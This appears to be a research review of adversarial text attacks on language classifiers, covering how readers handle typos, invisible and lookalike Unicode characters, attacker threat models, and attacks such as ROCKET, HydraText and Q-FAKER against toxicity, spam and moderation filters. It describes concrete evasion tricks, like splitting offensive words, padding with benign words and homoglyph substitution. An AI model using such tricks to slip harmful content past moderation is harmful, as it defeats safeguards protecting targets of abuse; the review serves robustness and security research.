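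Readers also notice some kinds of misspelling more than others. Søby and colleagues cite earlier French research in which typos such as "toujousr" for *toujours* attracted more attention than grammar errors, while misspellings that keep the sound of the word, such as "essentiellemment", attracted less. A misspelling is also harder to notice if it keeps the word's letters. *Single Word Reading in the Real World* (Mirault and Grainger, 2021) found that people in a simulated driving task had more trouble recognising "Hihgway" as a non-word than "Hifpway". Some readers miss each of these visible changes, so a test that assumes readers notice every typo is wrong about many of them.

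### What a misspelling costs the reader

A message that spread on the internet in 2003 said that the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last stay in place, and attributed the finding to Cambridge University. Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there and traced the idea to a 1976 doctoral thesis from Nottingham. Its author recalled that one fast reader had noticed only four or five errors on a page of muddled text.

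Davis explains that the message is easy to read partly because of how its words were jumbled. Short words stay intact, many of the swapped letters are next to each other, and the text is predictable. He applied the same rule to a news headline and got "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", which is much harder to read. Some jumbled sentences have more than one solution. For example, "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, or shapers with points and pleats.

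Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, used an eye tracker to measure how much jumbled letters hinder reading. Thirty students read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had two letters swapped.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Slower than normal by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
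| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, although half said they had not understood a few words. Replacing letters disrupts reading much more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading took twice as long when similar-looking letters replaced some of the inner ones ("pncblem") and four times as long when dissimilar letters replaced the first ones ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered in nearly all of these cases.

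Age seems to make little difference to the overall pattern. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 adults aged 18 to 27 and 20 aged 65 to 76. Both groups understood sentences with swapped letters normally, and both slowed down most when the outer letters were swapped. The older readers had more trouble with swapped first letters when rereading.

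Swapping letters is an easy way to generate typos by program, but swaps are a small share of the errors people make. *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (Hahn, Bisk and colleagues, 2019) compared swaps with misspellings taken from a collection of corrected writing. Sixteen people read newspaper articles in which 10% or 50% of the words contained an error. They answered 72% of the questions correctly, about the same as the 70% in an earlier experiment with error-free versions of the articles. When they first reached a misspelled word, they spent about 265 milliseconds on it, compared with 243 on a correct one. When half of the words contained errors, readers slowed down slightly even on the correct words, probably because the errors around them made the next word harder to predict.

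Readers found real misspellings easier than letter swaps, and they skipped fewer words in text with swaps. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to familiar letter patterns. "Inocent" looks like an English word, whereas "innocetn" ends in a letter combination that is rare in English. They trained a small language model to predict text one letter at a time, and text that the model predicted less well also took people longer to read. A model that worked with whole words predicted the opposite effect, because it treated every misspelling as an unknown word.

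Most attacks of this kind make only a handful of typos, which slow a reader by a fraction of a second and usually don't obscure the meaning. The difficulty rises with the number of errors and depends heavily on which letters change. Edit distance counts the errors but ignores their position, so it gives "probelm" and "rpoblem" the same score.

### Legibility as the only requirement

If readers can tolerate visible errors, researchers could stop requiring that changes be hard to notice and require only that people can still read the text. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, call this readability legibility and define it by whether a literate person can decipher the altered words. They argue that a disguised hateful comment can still hurt its target as long as the target can read it.

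Seth and colleagues collected legibility judgements for about 7,600 common English words. A program replaced some letters in each word with similar-looking characters, drawn from more than 12,000 in scripts from around the world. Crowd workers saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and said which was easier to read, or that both or neither were legible. When three people judged the same pair, at least two agreed in about 93% of cases, and all three agreed in about half.

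The researchers then tested whether simple rules could predict the answers. A predictor that used only the share of letters changed and how far down the list of lookalikes the program had gone was 68% accurate at predicting whether a word was legible. A model that worked from an image of the disguised word was 87% accurate. So a cap on the number of changed letters is a poor guide to what people can read, at least for lookalike characters. It would reject some heavily altered words that people can read and accept some lightly altered ones that they can't.

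Seth and colleagues see a gap in robustness testing because most researchers look for the smallest change that breaks a model, which covers only some of the altered text a reader could decipher. They disguised toxic comments with their own method, filtered out illegible results, and lowered the accuracy of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, more than an earlier visual attack had.

*VertAttack* (2024) rearranges text so that people must read some of it vertically, which is an obvious change. Crowd workers who weren't told to read vertically still identified the sentiment of 77 out of 100 film-review sentences, compared with 81 when the sentences were unaltered. Automated classifiers' accuracy on altered text was between 7% and 26%.

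A changed word can be legible but have the wrong meaning. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because changing one letter often makes another word, such as "ban" for "man". An annotator who never sees the original would find "ban" perfectly legible, and the same goes for "not" in place of "now". Legibility is useful only if it means that the reader recovers the original word. Judging words one at a time also makes the test too strict, since readers of a whole sentence can use the context to work out a badly damaged word. The researchers accept this and describe their estimates as a lower bound. They also tested only lookalike characters, so their results provide little evidence about swapped or missing letters.

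Readers in the VertAttack study could have identified the sentiment correctly without deciphering every word, so a correct label is weaker evidence of legibility than being able to write out the original text.

### Changes that nobody can see

Seth and colleagues name one notable exception to the rule that readers can see changes to a text. In *Bad Characters* (2022), Boucher and colleagues used invisible characters and characters that look almost the same as the originals. According to *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), these changes fooled a variety of language systems.

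These attacks exploit the difference between the characters that a computer stores and the shapes that it draws on the screen. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which applies the same methods to program code, describes several ways to do it:

- A homoglyph is a lookalike character, such as the Cyrillic *а* in the table above.
- An invisible character takes up a place in the stored text and draws nothing.
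- A control character reverses the direction in which the screen displays a stretch of text. If an attacker stores the letters backwards and adds this control, the reader sees them in the right order and the model receives them reversed.

By the standard that researchers use for images, these are the best adversarial texts available. The reader sees no change, has no reason to suspect one and gets the whole meaning. (The disguise depends on the font, since two characters that look identical in one may differ slightly in another.)

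Invisible characters, display controls and homoglyphs are also the easiest changes to remove. A program can delete invisible characters, strip out or apply the display controls, and replace each homoglyph with its ordinary equivalent before the text reaches the model. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of character codes, publishes a table of characters that are meant to look the same and another of characters that people commonly confuse. Some clean-up also happens incidentally. Seth and colleagues found that BERT's tokenizer strips most accents, turning "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you", so an attack that adds only accents has almost no effect on the model even though readers notice the change.

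This kind of clean-up has to be selective, because Cyrillic letters belong in Russian text and right-to-left languages need the display controls. But a program can usually tell that a single Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word is out of place, and it can restore the original without understanding the sentence. Correcting "durg" is harder because the program has to guess which word the writer meant, and "drug" and "dung" are both plausible from the letters alone.

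## What the attacker needs the altered text to do

A Cyrillic *а* is harder to notice than the typo "durg", but which one an attacker prefers depends on who will read the message and what the attacker wants that reader to do.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that researchers had mostly skipped the question of what an attacker needs the altered input to do. They reviewed papers that propose defences against small changes, mainly to images, and justify the work on security grounds. Well over fifty of these papers used roughly the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may alter it within a norm bound, and wins if the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real attackers who work under those rules.

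### How much freedom an attacker has

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of rules for what the attacker may submit. The last column of the table shows how each set applies to a visible typo.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Real example | Is a visible typo allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found | No |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirated broadcast | Yes, if people can still read it |
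| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that must get past guards | Only where ordinary writers make such errors |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain kind of content | Email spam | Yes, if people can still read it |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces | Yes |

The first two rules give the attacker a particular input to alter, and the other three let the attacker write something new. Someone who wants to get one specific message past a filter has to alter that message. A spammer who only wants to advertise a product can write a new advertisement. No reader will compare it with an earlier version, so its distance from an original doesn't matter.

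Such an attacker may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong. If a filter misses one abusive message in 20, and the misses are independent, a person with 20 abusive messages has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through unaltered. Defences against small changes often reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

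Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, because it is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input. Researchers often give the example of someone who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that this person could knock the sign over instead.

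One of their examples of good practice is the work of Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who studied spammers' deliberate misspellings of words that filters associate with spam and designed a filter to cope with them. The filter still made errors, but it dealt with something attackers were actually doing.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence against small changes on an attacker who only has to preserve the content. They took the best defence then known for classifying handwritten digits and freely altered the background of each picture, leaving the digit and the pixels around it alone. People could still read the digits, but the classifier failed on all of them. Drawing a straight line across the picture at random also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of how it worked. Like an obvious misspelling in a text, these changes are easy to see but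 leave the content readable.

One of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, also helped write the 2014 paper on small image changes described earlier. Gilmer and colleagues report that he and his 2014 co-authors meant the norm bound as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped the solutions would carry over to other problems. So far, the solutions don't seem to have carried over. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that work on small changes is still useful basic research and may later matter for security.

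*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes security from general robustness. It calls the emphasis on tiny changes excessive for security, since there is no reason to forbid a large change that the machine fails to detect. But small changes matter for general robustness because, for example, ordinary wear on a sensor should not change a model's answer. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that errors caused by visible changes are just as important as those caused by changes people can't see, and perhaps more common.

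### Three readers of one message

Suppose a film forum has a filter that blocks messages that give away the ending, and someone posts "The btuler did it" to get past it. What the poster needs the message to do depends on the reader.

A friend who asked for the ending is a willing reader. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. The pirate has to evade a program that compares the stream with the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers accept a cropped picture, a large border or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can enjoy the match. A willing reader of text will probably go further and work out a badly damaged word, or agree on a code in advance.

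Another forum member who scrolls past and learns the ending by accident is a neutral reader. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who posts compromising pictures of another person on social media to harass them. Viewers are neither helping the attacker nor trying to stop them, so the victim only has to be recognisable. A neutral reader will not work hard to decode a message, so the text must be readable almost at a glance. "Btuler" probably is, while a heavily respelled word might not be. Noticing the typo does not matter, because the reader learns the ending either way.

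A suspicious reader will act against the message if something seems wrong. Gilmer and colleagues imagine banned people trying to enter an area where cameras check faces and guards watch for odd behaviour. The banned people's disguises must look like real faces but need not resemble any earlier photograph. For text, the suspicious reader might be a moderator or the person the message is meant to deceive, and the two object to different things.

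Hiding an alteration helps an attacker mainly when the alteration itself would arouse suspicion. A film forum moderator objects to the spoiler, and will delete "The butler did it" just as quickly if the alteration is perfectly hidden. Someone reading a fake message from a bank objects to being tricked, and an odd spelling may reveal the trick.

### The argument against requiring stealth

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, made a similar argument specifically about text. They say that researchers use adversarial texts for four purposes and tend to mix them up:

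- Security research shows how an attacker could defeat a system in use.
- Evaluation measures how well a model copes with the varied input of its users.
- Explanation uses a model's errors to work out how it reaches its decisions.
- Data augmentation adds altered texts to the training data to improve the model.

Chen and colleagues accept that changes should be small in data augmentation, where the aim is to produce high-quality training examples. They object to papers that claim a security purpose but follow rules better suited to other purposes. Of the eleven earlier attack papers they surveyed, only three included fake news or hate speech. The other eight used tasks such as classifying film reviews or sorting news by topic, which few people have a reason to attack.

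They then consider someone who wants to post an offensive message, get it past the filter and have readers understand it. None of this requires hiding the change, so rules that demand high cosine similarity or low perplexity add nothing. Such rules may not produce a usable message. In one of their examples, PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, turned "place" into "topographic" and "toaster" into "wassailer". The version based on real attackers' habits put a space inside the offensive word and added friendly words at the end, and readers could still understand it.

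Chen and colleagues also object to what attack papers assume about the attacker. Most attacks need the classifier's confidence scores, which a person posting on a social network never sees. Many submit hundreds of versions of each text, and some need language models or large dictionaries, but an attacker can be anyone, including someone without these resources. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing attacks with access only to the classifier's decisions. They also rank the attacker's goals, putting fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries first. Small edits and fluent, grammatical text are secondary goals, to be dropped when they conflict with the first three.

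This ranking applies only to security. Chen and colleagues say that synonym attacks, if done properly, are still useful for the other three purposes. But visible typos also fit their definition of evaluation, since they are part of that varied input.

### Testing attacks on filters

To test attacks by these priorities, Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering five security tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake reviews, toxic posts, spam and sensitive information in company emails. They trained a BERT-base model on each dataset, and these models correctly classified between 92.1% and 99.7% of the unaltered texts.

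A later, unrelated collection, AdvBench with a capital B, contains harmful requests for testing whether chatbots refuse them. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker alters a text so that a classifier mislabels it. In the other, the attacker tries to make a chatbot produce something forbidden or untrue, often by adding instructions to the prompt.

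Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple attack called ROCKET to imitate real attackers. They collected tricks from social media posts, experienced practitioners, earlier papers and attack competitions, and kept those that need no special knowledge. The tricks would turn "butler" into "but ler", "but^ler", "buler", "bulter" or "but1er". ROCKET first adds irrelevant words that are common in texts the filter accepts, then alters a few of the text's own words at random and submits the result. It repeats this until the filter accepts the text or the attempt reaches a limit.

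ROCKET was compared with five earlier attacks. The table shows two of them: DeepWordBug, which makes typos, and BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the average number of queries. DeepWordBug's results are for the stronger of its two settings.

| Dataset | ROCKET | DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 7.2%, 300 | 0.2%, 287 | 7.0%, 3,967 |
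| Satirical news (SATNews) | 4.4%, 324 | 1.9%, 431 | 30.6%, 5,102 |
| Unverified reviews (Amazon-LB) | 38.7%, 219 | 12.4%, 162 | 43.0%, 1,625 |
| Computer-generated reviews (CGFake) | 97.2%, 37 | 68.8%, 75 | 94.6%, 401 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets (HSOL) | 72.4%, 19 | 85.4%, 22 | 56.8%, 139 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw2018) | 64.2%, 79 | 57.6%, 46 | 40.4%, 451 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 1.1%, 60 | 0.0%, 264 | 2.2%, 4,336 |
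| Spam (Enron) | 6.5%, 57 | 0.0%, 182 | 1.4%, 2,955 |
| Sensitive emails (EDENCE) | 84.5%, 21 | 79.9%, 27 | 90.3%, 141 |
| Sensitive emails (FAS) | 82.0%, 53 | 77.6%, 40 | 92.4%, 306 |

BERT-Attack succeeded more often than ROCKET on five of the ten datasets, and by a wide margin on satirical news, so the simple tricks are not always better at fooling a classifier. But BERT-Attack needed about 6 to 72 times as many queries. Someone who submits 5,000 slightly different versions of the same message is likely to attract attention, however they are worded.

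No attack, including the three not shown, succeeded on more than 6.5% of the emails in either spam dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures on spam and news to the attacks having access only to the classifiers' decisions, and to the features of these tasks, on which the classifiers are very accurate. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since the classifier for computer-generated reviews was 99.1% accurate and ROCKET still fooled it 97.2% of the time.

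The length of the texts may matter more. Texts averaged about 300 words or more in the four datasets where ROCKET's success rate was below 10%, and 100 words or fewer in the other six. A long email with a few damaged words still contains plenty of other evidence that it is spam. The spammers Sculley and colleagues studied probably faced filters that relied more on particular words.

### Whether the harmful meaning survived

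Success rates include every altered text that fools the classifier, even if it no longer says anything harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore asked people to compare altered fake reviews and toxic posts with the originals. For each attack and task, three people rated each of 100 pairs. A score of 2 meant the text fully kept its harmful meaning, 1 meant the meaning had become ambiguous, and 0 meant it was gone.

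| Attack | Fake reviews | Toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug, fewer edits | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, more edits | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| SememePSO | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 0.35 |

An average rating of 0.35 means that at most 35 of BERT-Attack's 100 toxic posts kept any of their harmful meaning, and at most 17 kept all of it. For ROCKET, at least 98 kept all of it. BERT-Attack's success rates of 40% to 57% on toxic posts therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve with it. Chen and colleagues did not collect ratings for news, spam or sensitive emails, so it is unknown how much of BERT-Attack's lead on the emails would remain after the same check.

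Replacing words is especially damaging in toxic posts because the offensive word usually matters most to the classifier and is also central to the post's meaning. A milder replacement fools the classifier by making the post less offensive. Typos can cause the same problem if they garble the offensive word, which may be why DeepWordBug scored a perfect 2.00 on reviews but only 1.03 to 1.45 on toxic posts.

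ROCKET's 1.98, however, reflects added words as well as typos. On toxic posts, its average edit distance was about 1,083 characters, compared with 9 to 53 for the other attacks. ROCKET added the same friendly word to the end of each post 180 times, which accounts for about 1,080 characters and leaves only three or four edits to the post itself. The tweets averaged 14 words, so most of each altered text was padding. DeepWordBug adds no padding, so it gives cleaner evidence about typos. In its gentler setting, it fooled the tweet classifier 56.4% of the time.

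The padding also made ROCKET's toxic posts score as much more fluent than the originals, with perplexity 96% to 98% lower. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the language model had seen a lot of informal text in training. A simpler explanation is that a word repeated 180 times is very easy to predict. Either way, a fluency check would have accepted texts that any reader would find bizarre.

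### Readers who have to believe the message

The main reply to this argument comes from Dyrmishi and colleagues, who hold that an altered message must still convince its reader after it gets past the filter. They apply this to hate speech and spam as well as to fake news and phishing. In one of their examples, an attack replaced the names of a real person and place in a fake news story with names that do not exist. The story got past the detector, but readers would not have believed it.

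The point is persuasive for fake news and phishing, but less so for hate speech, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' own examples suggest. They say that a phishing email fails if its vocabulary and grammar are awkward, and that hate speech fails if people do not perceive it as hateful. People can still recognize an insult that contains a readable typo.

Chen and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They write that spam and fake news get a better response if the text is fluent and looks natural, and say they rank quality second only when the goals conflict. The concession affects much of Advbench, because news, reviews and spam all have to persuade someone. The ratings of fake reviews measured whether the meaning survived, not whether a shopper would believe a review full of broken words.

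An occasional typo in a review might do no harm, since real shoppers make typos too. In the dataset that contrasts computer-generated reviews with human ones, a typo is even a reasonable clue that a person wrote the text. That may be one reason ROCKET was so successful there.

There is direct evidence that typos work against the attacker in phishing. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed 470 people screenshots of web pages from 15 well-known brands and asked whether each page was genuine. Half the participants saw genuine pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw genuine pages mixed with phishing pages that had got past a detector. The researchers had made some of these by adding random typos, a background image, a few small images at the bottom, or a password box that showed the password.

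Three of these four changes left the pages about as deceptive as ordinary phishing. Typos made them less deceptive, and people noticed the typos significantly more often, although a new background changes much more of the page. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so the study probably overstates how often people would notice in daily life. The result still supports an assumption that Dyrmishi and colleagues had not tested, at least for messages that pretend to come from a large company.

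Real phishers seem to accept changes that make their pages easier for people to recognise. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection, and Yuan and colleagues used pages from a similar collection, which had got past a commercial detector. Some had blurry logos or patterned backgrounds. Participants recognised them as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Yuan and colleagues point out that getting past the detector is necessary but not sufficient for a phishing page to succeed.

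### Moderators and automatic checks

A second reply is that moderators will remove text that looks odd. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an automatic filter checks every post and people review the doubtful ones. If the filter confidently accepts a post, a moderator may never see it unless a user reports it. The alteration therefore has to make the filter confidently accept the post, and how it looks to a moderator matters only later.

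Yang and colleagues also tested this on current systems, whereas Chen and colleagues had attacked only BERT-base. They placed harmful phrases inside harmless text and used spacing, emphasis and layout to make the phrases stand out to readers. With three queries per text, readers recognised more than 86% of the harmful content, while 13 moderation systems, some of them commercial, detected less than 1%. These changes affect layout rather than spelling, so the figures do not apply to typos. The attack works only if readers notice the changes, whereas researchers required the change to the panda image to go unnoticed.

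User reports limit how long such a post stays up. Gilmer and colleagues mention these reports as a reason a platform might tolerate a weak classifier, and suggest that a site might ban people the first time they upload prohibited material. Making the changes hard to notice would not protect the uploader from a report about the content itself, although it might make the evasion harder to prove.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, take the opposite position to Chen and colleagues and call stealth "essential for practical attackers". They argue that texts with obvious changes would struggle to get past automatic detectors for unusual input, let alone people. The point about detectors is a serious one, and it applies to typos too because spelling checkers can detect them.

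Their attack, HydraText, replaces words and pursues three goals at once. If $S$ is the set of replacements, it tries to maximise

$$f_1(S) = 1 - P(\text{correct label}), \qquad f_2(S) = -|S|, \qquad f_3(S) = \text{similarity to the original}$$

The first goal, $f_1$, is to fool the classifier, the second is to replace few words, and the third is to stay close to the original meaning, as measured by a sentence encoder. This version of $f_1$ requires the classifier's scores, but another version requires only its decisions. The program keeps a pool of candidates, none of which is at least as good as another on all three goals. In each round it picks one candidate and makes three new ones by replacing one more word, restoring one original word, or exchanging one replacement for another. After at most 2,000 rounds it returns the candidate that does best on the first goal.

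HydraText fooled BERT on every one of 2,132 film reviews while replacing an average of 3.74% of the words. Many of its changes are subtle, such as turning a "solid performance" into a "dependable performance". When five film fans rated altered review sentences, HydraText did better than two earlier attacks:

| Attack | Kept the original label | Naturalness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| HydraText | 77.78% | 3.59 |
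| PSO | 66.67% | 3.18 |
| GADe | 62.96% | 2.96 |

On this scale, 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "more like human-written", so even an attack built for stealth left these readers somewhat unsure. It also changed the label of more than one sentence in five.

Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test their claim about practical attackers. They attacked classifiers of film reviews and news topics, and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, none of which involves a moderator or a victim. They cite spam disguised with words from legitimate emails as an example of a real threat, but that is close to ROCKET's padding and need not be subtle. With access only to BERT's decisions, HydraText needed an average of 1,229 queries for each film review and 3,804 for each news item, so it may suit a researcher looking for a model's weaknesses better than someone with a social network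 account.

### Stealth in later security tests

Not all researchers who used Advbench shared its creators' priorities. Na and colleagues used eight of its datasets to test Q-FAKER, an attack that sends no queries to the target. They argue that many queries would look suspicious, so sending none helps hide the attack from the system's operator. When they limited earlier attacks to ten queries per text, most almost never succeeded. DeepWordBug succeeded on 8.1% of the toxic comments and 7.1% of the tweets.

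Q-FAKER trains a small substitute classifier on a different dataset for the same task. It keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, rewrite the second half, steering it towards words that mislead the substitute. It then submits the result to the target classifier once. This fooled the target on 54.6% and 43.3% of the sensitive emails in the two datasets, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% of the spam.

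This is a very large change by edit distance, and Na and colleagues did not limit it. But they measured cosine similarity, perplexity and grammar errors, and had people rate how natural the texts looked and how well they kept the meaning. On two datasets, four raters scored the altered texts 4.11 and 3.87 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.93 and 3.64 for the originals. The altered texts scored 3.84 and 3.82 for keeping the meaning. When Q-FAKER kept less than half of the original, it fooled the classifier more often, but the similarity fell sharply.

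Checking the quality of altered texts matters even when the attacker doesn't need stealth. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) used more than 20 attack methods to generate 940,000 altered toxic texts, then had models and people screen them for quality. Many were invalid, and the researchers kept 264,000, or 28%. These still fooled current toxicity filters, including commercial services.

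## How realistic misspellings are generated

The main argument for testing with visible misspellings is that people write them, but this supports a particular test only if its misspellings resemble real ones. Real misspellings are fairly rare in most text, as Sperduti and Moreo point out, so collecting enough of them is slow. Researchers therefore usually use a program to add misspellings to a clean dataset. The table shows the main kinds of change, using "tomorrow" as the example.

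| Source of the error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random insertion | tomkorrow |
| Random deletion | tomorrw |
| Swap of neighbouring letters | tomrorow |
| Random substitution | tomoxrow |
| Neighbouring key | tomotrow |
| Lookalike character | tom0rrow |
| Sound-alike spelling | tomoro |
| Recorded human error | tommorow |

A person could have typed any of these misspellings, and Sperduti and Moreo say the same of computer-generated misspellings in general. A single misspelling therefore can't show whether a test is realistic. That depends on which errors the whole collection contains, how often they occur and in which words.

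### Random edits

DeepWordBug, one of the attacks compared earlier, alters words more or less at random. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) describes its four operations, which turn "Computer" into "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues chose these operations to keep the text readable, without trying to match the errors people make.

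Realism made no difference to one of the two models they attacked. That classifier looked up each word in a fixed list and treated every word outside the list as the same "unknown" word, so one misspelling worked as well as another. The four operations gave similar results, except that swaps did somewhat worse because each counted as two of the permitted edits. The choice of word mattered far more. Across eight datasets, with up to 30 edits per text, misspelling randomly chosen words reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 7% on average, while misspelling the words that most influenced the classifier reduced it by 68%.

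Gao and colleagues also argue that a random edit will rarely turn one word into another, since there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. But an edited word is more likely to be a real word than a random string is, because it is only one letter away from a real word and short words have many real neighbours. For example, one edit turns "team" into "tea", "tear", "term" or "seam".

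### Neighbouring keys

A typist who misses a key often hits the one next to it, which is why many typo generators replace letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) does this with the keyboard layouts of different languages. The error generator in *KeySense* (2026) is fitted to records of where people's fingertips land on a touchscreen, and it alters letters that are awkward to reach more often than others.

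Missed keys are only some of the errors typists make. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, distinguish slips, where the finger does something the typist did not intend, from lapses, where the typist forgets a letter, and mistakes, where the typist misreads the screen and thinks the text is correct. They built a simulated typist that makes all three and compared it with earlier measurements of people copying phrases on touchscreens. These are the human error rates:

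| Typists | Wrong letter | Extra letter | Missing letter | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 young adults | 3.47% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| 8 people with Parkinson's disease | 12.38% | 6.63% | 1.13% | 0.69% |
| 15 people aged 67 to 89 | 5.80% | 4.60% | 10.80% | 0.00% |
| Volunteers in an online typing test | 1.78% | 0.97% | 0.94% | 0.08% |

The first three groups could not correct their errors, while the volunteers could. Swaps were the rarest error in every group, and made up only about one error in fifty among the young adults and the volunteers. A test made entirely of swapped letters therefore represents typists badly. A test made of neighbouring-key errors represents the young adults better, but misses the older people's most common error, which was leaving letters out.

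The number of errors also matters. The online volunteers left 3.44% of their keystrokes wrong, while 30 Finnish typists who were told to leave no errors left 0.56% wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, about 16% of the volunteers' five-letter words would contain one, compared with about 3% of the Finnish typists'. Many tests put errors in a much larger share of words than this.

Typists who copy a phrase can also see how each word is spelled, which removes one common cause of misspelling. A phone's autocorrection can replace the intended word with a different, correctly spelled one, and none of the letter-by-letter methods imitates this error.

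### Lookalike characters

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) can add a space inside a word ("f oolish"), delete a letter ("folish"), swap two letters ("fooilsh"), replace a letter with a lookalike character or one from a neighbouring key ("fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with a similar one ("silly"). Deletions and swaps leave the first and last letters alone, which helps readability. Li and colleagues report that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

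For each influential word, the attack tries all five changes and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Even if people do make each kind of change, the resulting mix of changes is less realistic because it depends on the classifier's weaknesses.

VIPER replaces characters only with lookalikes. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) set the probability that it replaces each character and give it up to 20 substitutes. They tried three ways of choosing the substitutes. The first compares small images of the characters and can turn an *h* into a *b*. The second uses the official Unicode descriptions, so any character described as a small letter *i* can replace an *i*, including the Cyrillic *и*, which looks more like a backwards *n*. The third and simplest adds a fixed accent to each letter.

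Six people tried to retype the original sentences from the altered ones. Even when VIPER replaced characters with a probability of 80%, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average, so the text was still readable. Eger and colleagues justify the attack by pointing to online spellings such as "n00b" and "w!k!p3d!4". But these use digits and punctuation from an ordinary keyboard, whereas VIPER can produce "přôfêssoř" in a sentence where most other words are altered in the same way, and few people write like that.

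### Errors from edit histories

When someone corrects a typo in a Wikipedia article, the site keeps both versions, so a program can compare them and list the misspellings people have used for each word. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) used such lists in an early and influential test of translation systems. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, the German from Wikipedia and writing by language learners, and the Czech from essays by non-native speakers.

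"Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation" used transcripts of TED talks and replaced every word that had a recorded error, choosing at random if there were several. This changed 41% of the French words in the test set, 40% of the German and 51% of the Czech. The paper also tested four kinds of synthetic error. The first swapped a pair of letters in each word of four letters or more ("noise" to "nosie"), and the second replaced one letter per word with a neighbouring key ("noide"). The third scrambled the inner letters of each word ("nisoe"), and the fourth scrambled all of them ("iones").

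They tested three translation systems that they or others had trained on clean text. Char2char read and wrote individual characters, Nematus used byte-pair encoding, and charCNN built a representation of each word from its letters. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores (higher is better) for translation into English.

| Language and system | Clean | Natural errors | Swaps | Neighbouring keys | All letters scrambled |
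|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
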